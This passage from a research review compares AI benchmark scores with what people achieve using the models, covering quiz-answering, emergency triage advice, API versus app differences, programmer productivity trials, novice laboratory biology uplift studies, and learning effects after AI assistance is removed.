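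The gap between the two models was also much smaller when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in free text, but its users led Llama's by only 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. Chang and colleagues suggest that a developer might therefore prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device. But the assisted scores include questions people could have answered without help. Measured by improvement over the unaided score, GPT-4o was still roughly twice as helpful as Llama. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's users scored about 20 points above the unaided score, and Llama's users scored 8 or 12 points above it, depending on the condition.

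*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported reversals, in which a model that scored worse alone helped people more. In that study, 342 crowd workers answered MMLU questions, half of them with help from one of four language models released before ChatGPT. TextBabbage, a small version of GPT-3, had the lowest accuracy alone, yet people did best on nutrition questions with its help. On US foreign policy, people did better with the model that scored worst alone than with the one that scored best. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such cases were a minority. There were only six questions per subject, so a reversal within one subject could easily be chance. ChatBench is a stronger test because it has 396 questions, and there GPT-4o led or tied in every subject.

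Subject averages can agree even if the model and its users fail on different questions. Chang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between free-text and assisted accuracy across individual questions, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. At 0.45, free-text accuracy accounts for about a fifth (0.45²) of the variation in assisted accuracy between questions.

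Some of the weakness could be noise, because only a limited number of participants answered each question. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated what would happen if every participant were just another run of the model. For a question that the model got right with probability p and that n participants had answered, they drew an invented number of right answers, x, from the binomial distribution:

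x ~ Binomial(n, p)

They then correlated the invented accuracies, x/n, with the model's real ones and repeated the exercise 100 times. The correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. This kind of noise therefore explains little of the gap between 0.45 and 1.

Knowing how hard people find a question helps somewhat in predicting assisted accuracy. A linear model that used both unaided and free-text accuracy reached a correlation of 0.63 with assisted accuracy in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition. Free-text accuracy predicted users' improvement over their unaided score even less well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. These correlations are harder to interpret, because a difference between two noisy figures is noisier than either and the researchers did not simulate a ceiling for them.

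### What users leave out and what they catch

Chang and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Participants entered a near-exact version of the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. The rest departed from this sequence in ways that the benchmark does not reproduce.

The researchers looked at conversations in which a participant got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So in nearly two thirds of them, the model never gave the participant a right answer. Llama gave the right answer in 23% of 116 such conversations.

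Participants often asked a related but vaguer question, or left out a fact that the problem needed. Someone who asks which number does not round to 500, without listing the four options, gives the model nothing to choose from. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations, the first real message was not a near-exact version of the question. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the users' wording caused the errors. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because as many as 66% of all conversations may have had similarly loose wording. The high share of unclear and wrong replies to questions that the model otherwise never missed is better evidence.

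Participants also correctly answered some questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In the conversations where this happened, the model gave the right answer 49% of the time with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, so the participant's way of asking seems to have helped. In around 10%, the model began with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. In the rest, participants chose correctly without a right answer from the model. Some of them were lucky, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

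The balance between these two effects depends on the model. When a model is nearly always right, its users have few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. Users of GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. For Llama, the figures were 39% and 44%. Participants also corrected Llama's wrong answers more often, partly because it gave more of them. As a result, the 25-point gap between the models shrank when people used them.

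People still gained more from the chatbots than they lost. In the answer-first condition, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and abandoned 10% of their right ones. Most were probably following the model's advice rather than rethinking the problem. In a mathematics pilot, 63 of 66 changes from a wrong to a right answer matched the option the model had given. Good advice was also easier to follow in ChatBench, where users could compare the reply with four printed options, than in the Oxford trial, where participants had to name a condition in their own words.

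These figures may change as users gain practice. Lee and colleagues found that over a session, users phrased fewer of their prompts as questions and more often included the answer options. They also found that users could misjudge how much a model helped. In a crossword task, users rated one model as significantly more helpful than the other three, but it significantly raised their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another.

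### Emergency advice as a letter and as prose

The effect of answer format is also central to a dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the service for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They found that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

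The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with added data such as laboratory results. They tested each of the resulting 60 cases in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance made it hard to get care. They instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, and then choose one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for the emergency department now. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first.

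Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Testing the 16 variants of each gave 64 responses. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of them, 28 of which were for asthma. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it chose D all 128 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop.

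The 51.6% is a much less precise estimate than one would expect from 64 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues report under-triage rates of 0%, 31%, 81% and 94% for the four cases. The standard error would be about 6 percentage points if the 64 responses were independent, but it is about 22 when the four cases are treated as the sample. One of the journal's reviewers raised a similar objection to the whole study, saying that variants with little effect on the answers did not amount to 960 separate tests.

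The same reviewer had asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to consider letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and then sorting the replies into the four levels. They replied that they had not tested other prompts and had chosen letters to make the results reproducible and limit subjective interpretation. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real patients would probably fare worse, since the written cases were complete and clear. The Oxford trial supports this concern about incomplete messages, but it does not show how requiring a letter affects the score.

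Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The latest version of the paper reports two studies with overall results in opposite directions.

For the first study, language models drafted 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 63.6% under the original restrictions and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and could reply freely. The researchers then changed only the answer format of the asthma case. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 runs, respectively, when they had to answer with a letter. All three recommended it in all 25 runs when they could answer in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

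An earlier version of the paper reported only this study and claimed that natural conversation restored triage performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now write that this claim does not hold in general. The new scenarios differed from the originals, and the main comparison changed both the models' background instructions and the answer format.

Their second study used the original 60 cases and six models. A language model rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted all the free-text replies, including their own, into the four levels. A reply counted as accurate if its recommendation fell within the range the original team had accepted.

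| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, 60 cases | Under-triage, 4 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original template with letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, patient-style messages with free replies produced the lowest accuracy. The overall differences are small, and the significance tests did not account for the same cases being used across models, but the differences on the four emergencies are much larger. Models that under-triaged in 16.7% of responses with the original prompt appeared to under-triage in half of their free-text responses.

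The free-text replies were less alarming than that rate suggests. Every reply counted as under-triage was scored as level C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically named the condition and advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. This advice falls between C and the next level on the four-level scale, the emergency department now. The automatic judges chose C because they had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

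When the models had to answer the same patient-style message with a letter choice, they chose D in all 12 runs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe this as identical advice with a different score, but their design cannot show that the advice was identical, because the letters and the free-text replies came from separate runs. A model may pick the more cautious option when it has to choose. One way to test this would be to ask for free-text advice and a letter in the same reply.

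The answer format does not explain the failures on the asthma case without measurements. The six models together chose D in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, in 2 of 12 when asked for a letter after the patient-style message, and in none with free text. Either the models underestimate this kind of attack or the D label is too strict. The physician who audited the replies did not think D was the only defensible answer, but the three physicians on the original team had chosen it based on clinical guidelines. Since asthma supplied most of the original failures, this disagreement matters as much to the 51.6% figure as the answer format does.

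Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini according to the original team's log. Their 16.7% is also not comparable with the 51.6%, because they used only the baseline variant of each case. ChatGPT Health made one mistake on those four baseline prompts, a rate of 25%.

The wider problem is that every format ended after one reply. In free text, 60% of replies gave advice that depended on information the model did not yet have, and 37% included a direct question that a real patient could have answered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests with scripted patient answers, so that the model can get this information before it is scored.

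Newer chatbots still sometimes under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The questions and scoring differ from those in the dispute, so these rates do not show whether models have improved since January.

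### The same prompt in the app and through the API

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model, while most people use a website or an app. The earlier comparison with 800 users' own accounts could not separate the effect of their stored history from the effect of the app.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface between March and May 2026. They excluded users' history from the comparison by using new accounts with memory switched off and opening a fresh chat for every question. They disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to search. They sent each prompt through the two routes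 within seconds of each other and repeated everything five times.

The prompts came from nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities, and the researchers used a condensed set of 858 of their questions. The other three test social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (the tendency to side with the user). All seven systems scored higher through the API than on the websites, by 1.9 to 4.6 points and by 3.4 on average. The websites were also less consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

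Some gaps were much larger than the averages. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website than through the API. The largest difference was on the sycophancy test, which describes a personal conflict first from one side and then with the roles reversed, and counts how often the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website, so an API test would have made it look less sycophantic than it was for website users. The website did better in some other combinations of system and benchmark.

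These differences can change which system scores higher. On the bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and website rankings was 0.52. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96% and small fluctuations could reorder them. On the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. The two rankings therefore agreed much less when systems were only a point or two apart than when their scores differed widely.

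Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the websites by adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' hidden instructions for five of the systems. This brought consistency close to the websites' level but left the typical accuracy gap almost unchanged, at 6.4 points instead of 6.5. These figures ignore the direction of each gap, which is why they exceed 3.4. Changing the randomness of the replies made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one test. The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that providers ran exactly the same model on their websites and through the API.

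ChatBench users fell short of GPT-4o's free-text score, but differences between a commercial chatbot app and the API cannot explain the gap. The users worked on a page the researchers had built, with the same model settings as in the model-alone tests. People who put the same questions to a commercial chatbot would face any such differences as well as the difficulty of asking clearly.

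## Programming and laboratory biology: test scores against work completed

A ChatBench question takes a few minutes and has one right answer. Skilled work can take hours or weeks and requires more than knowing the answer. Researchers in programming and laboratory biology have therefore run trials that measure how long people take to complete tasks or how much they finish. In several of these trials, models that did very well on written tests gave people small or uncertain gains, and one group of software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

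### Benchmark order and programmers' speed

HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, scored by running the model's code against test cases. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with better scores make programmers faster. The researchers gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to finish as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while others had a model that either completed code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. As in ChatBench, the model's only information about the task was what the participant typed. The researchers assigned participants at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later.

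People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table lists the models from the lowest HumanEval score to the highest.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |
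| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | n/a | 6.9 |

The benchmark identified the least useful model but did not distinguish among the other three. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

The size of a model's benchmark lead poorly predicted how much time its users saved. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop helping users after a certain point. Their study was too small to establish this, because each condition had only about 25 to 35 people. The interval around the 8.3% estimate runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so the true benefit could be large.

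The effect of AI on completion time also varied by type of task. Participants with AI spent 26.3% less time on reshaping data and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but they provide no evidence that a model helps people most on the problems used to test it.

The benchmark matched programmers' productivity better than their own preferences did. They accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, although it saved them about a minute per task. Some complained that its suggestions had little to do with their code, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the others'. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, so the mismatch between preference and productivity is less certain than it appears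 in the table.

Acceptance is also a crude measure, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the time savings.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

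Professional developers usually know their code well and have to satisfy colleagues who review it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied 16 such developers in a field trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

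Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they spent on each of 246 tasks, including changes that reviewers asked for. The researchers calculated

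S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. After adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks, S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when the developer could use it.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was 39 percentage points away from the measured result. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they predicted the relative lengths of individual tasks fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

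Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The study was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

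The trial did not test the model alone on the same tasks, so its results can't be used to calculate a gap like the one in ChatBench. The researchers did have preliminary results on several of the projects from AI agents, which work through a task without a person. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a job right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such code could pass a benchmark that only runs test cases, but the project's reviewers would send it back.

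Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. In one by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues cite, the speedup was 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server. Programmers had little existing code to understand, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The field trial is better evidence about experts working on mature projects, but it provides little evidence about beginners or new projects.

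The choice of outcome also matters. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19). A study that counted lines of code could have reported a productivity gain for these developers.

### The 2026 follow-up and the tasks it lost

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

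| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The slowdown had probably disappeared, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably saved developers more time than the new estimates suggest, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

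In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to 2 hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 76, so AI saves 24%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, even a perfectly randomized trial will find no saving. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that were submitted.

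The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the trial when they felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended work on new code, where AI might have saved more time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to adjust the second trial's results for missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speedup of 20%. This estimate deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup and is not offered as a best guess. Other problems are harder to adjust for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

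METR has since run a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), that gave everyone the same task so participants couldn't choose which work to submit. They had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is evidence that newer models help more on this task. The pilot did not compare AI with no AI, so it does not directly update the earlier estimates.

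Company records don't require anyone to work without AI, but they are harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote extra lines of code even though they were working more slowly, which is a reason to doubt that a line is still worth as much.

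*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews of new code took longer, drew more comments and led to more requests for revisions. Firms did not adopt the tools at random, so the design is weaker than a randomized trial, but it covers code review, which most coding benchmarks leave out. If a model writes code faster than reviewers can check it, switching to one with a higher coding score will add little to what the firm releases.

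### Written biology tests and a real laboratory

By 2025, models could outperform experts on written biology tests. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virus research. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialties. Such results raised concern that models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

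*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models helped novices with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models. Participants then worked alone towards set goals, and assessors judged their results without knowing who had used AI.

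The study had five tasks, and the main outcome was success in all three core ones, which together represent the main stages of making a virus. The researchers used only low-risk materials and a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on written questions in the same period, with many of the same models. Ten people without a science background answered most of these questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The table compares two of these written tests with the laboratory results. The rounded figures for individual laboratory tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial.

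| Test or task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

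Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI, who scored 22.2% on one written test and 31.0% on the other. In the laboratory, the groups with and without AI did not differ significantly on any single task among all participants, though cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

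The results were more favourable to AI when measured by partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step except the final one of molecular cloning. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Still, the results suggest that AI helped people get started and go further, even when they did not finish.

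### Why good written answers did not finish the work

Difficulty using the models can't be the whole explanation. In the ChatBench and Oxford studies, users missed many questions that the models could answer correctly. The novices in the written biology study also missed some, scoring 25.3% with AI on a third test, of molecular biology, while the models alone scored 49.2%. Yet their overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times. Both figures are well above the laboratory estimates.

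One difference is that in the written tests, experts had already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, and the novice could pass that description to a model. The laboratory participants had only a goal, so they had to notice that something was going wrong, work out what to ask and judge whether the reply was right. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may lack the knowledge to do any of these. The models also often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning, and participants with AI were no better than those without it at choosing the right materials for cloning.

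The other difference is manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement or the look of healthy cells better than text can. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models helped less than they had first believed, while people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped them. The trial can't separate the effect of manual skill from that of having to frame the questions.

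AI's advantage on written tasks also depended on what materials the comparison group had. In one long virology exercise, all participants received the most important published paper, and those with AI scored 53.4%, while those without AI scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where AI might have helped most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so this result is less reliable than the others.

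### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison considerably. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

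Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 13% and is strong evidence against the 27% forecast. But the predicted ratio between the two rates, 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for novices, but it is still uncertain whether they also overestimated the relative benefit of AI.

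Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it makes a very large benefit for novices in mid-2025 unlikely.

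### Later models and decisions about risk

The trial's result applies to the models, people and conditions of mid-2025. Later models may make fewer mistakes on tasks such as molecular cloning, and novices may become better at using them. Software that guides people through laboratory work could also change the result. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. The success rates without AI should stay valid for longer, because they depend on the difficulty of the work and on what people can find online. Later trials with similar tasks and participants can use them as a baseline.

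The conditions make it hard to draw conclusions even about the models of that time. The researchers made the work easier than it would be outside the study by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks, so participants did not have to organise a whole project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. Because they were novices, the trial also does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who could better judge its replies.

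A firm deciding whether to buy a coding assistant can lose money if it overestimates the benefit, so it needs a realistic estimate of the average effect. A model developer deciding on safety measures has reason to look at the top of the interval as well as the central estimate, because failing to notice that a model helps people cause serious harm could be far worse than taking unnecessary precautions. The trial's main comparison does not exclude a 2.62-fold increase, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% without AI to about 17% with it.

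Written tests are useful because developers can run them on every new model before release. A low score is some reassurance, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is unlikely to be much help with the work. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could act on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the score of a recent model, which ranks among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, as a measure of knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The model's developers also left out the 172 of the test's 279 questions that require images, although judging what one sees is part of laboratory work.

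Trials are better evidence of what people can achieve, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers may need to decide about a new model much sooner. Small trials can be faster. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices found a notable benefit on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to stricter safety measures for Claude Opus 4. But earlier studies of this kind sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. A developer can reasonably tighten its safeguards after a high test score or a worrying small trial, and still keep them in place when a trial finds no significant difference.

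## Learning and persistence: effects that appear after the model is gone

The trials of programmers and laboratory novices measured what people achieved while they could use a model. A student who gets every homework problem right with a chatbot may have learned the method or only copied the answers, and the assisted score is the same either way. To find out which, researchers have to test the student again without the model. A benchmark can't measure what the student learned because it scores only the model's output.

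*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI assistant. Once it was gone, they solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had worked without one.

### Three trials that took the model away

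In each trial, participants worked through a series of problems with or without an assistant, and then everyone attempted three more without help. The assistant could see the current problem and gave complete answers on request. Participants could skip any problem by clicking a button, and Liu and colleagues measured persistence by the share of problems skipped. In the reading trial, they also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

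The first trial had 12 practice problems on fractions, and its control group worked alone. Only the AI group lost a tool just before the test, and the interruption itself could have lowered its scores. The second fractions trial therefore gave the control group a side panel that also disappeared before the test. The panel showed solutions to three earlier problems, which both groups had already seen, so it added no new information. In the reading trial, the control group had a panel of general test-taking tips.

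In the reading trial, 201 people in the US worked on five practice problems with GPT-5 or with the tips. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or an easy first question, leaving 168. The table shows their results on the three final problems, along with those of 283 people from the second fractions trial who had solved all three of its easy opening problems.

| Final problems, no help | Solved | Skipped |
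|---|---|---|
| Reading, after using AI | 76% | 8% |
| Reading, control group | 89% | 1% |
| Fractions, after using AI | 78% | 7% |
| Fractions, control group | 85% | 5% |

The 13-point gap in reading equals 0.42 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.73. The effect could therefore be slight or fairly large. The fractions figures come from a check that Liu and colleagues ran in case more people had dropped out of one group than the other. The check excluded more than half of each group, and the difference in problems solved remained significant (p = 0.03).

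The evidence that people gave up more often is weaker. In the fractions check, chance could easily explain the difference in skipping (p = 0.47). In reading, the difference was significant, but 8% of the AI group's 255 final answers is about 20 skips, and a few people could account for most of them. The two outcomes also overlap because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. Skipping explains roughly 7 points of the 13-point gap in reading and 2 points of the 7-point gap in fractions, and wrong answers explain the rest.

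### Lost practice or lost persistence

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that unaided work feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Their trials do not test either idea, and lack of practice is a simpler explanation. The control group in the fractions trials had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many people in the AI group had let the assistant do the work. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem.

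Missing out on practice harms a student in a different way from becoming less willing to try. A third group that spent the same time on something unrelated would help to separate the two effects. If the AI users did no worse than that group, lost practice would be enough to explain the result.

In the second fractions trial, people who asked the assistant for answers did worse on the final problems than every other group, and worse than they had done on the opening problems. These results don't necessarily show harm beyond lost practice. The opening problems each took one operation and two of the final ones took several, so some decline would not be surprising. People also chose whether to ask for answers or hints, and those who cared least about fractions may have been the most likely to ask for answers.

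Participants earned the same no matter how many problems they solved, so skipping didn't reduce their pay. Since this was true for both groups, it can't by itself explain the gap, but a student with an exam to pass has more reason to keep trying. The whole reading session took about 13 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after participants lost access to the assistant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

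Studies of longer use are harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial learning platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. It compared problems AI could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work, but it did not randomly assign students to use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a colonoscopy study in which the AI was not a chatbot. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed in those hospitals over the same period.

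### Assistance that did not lower later scores

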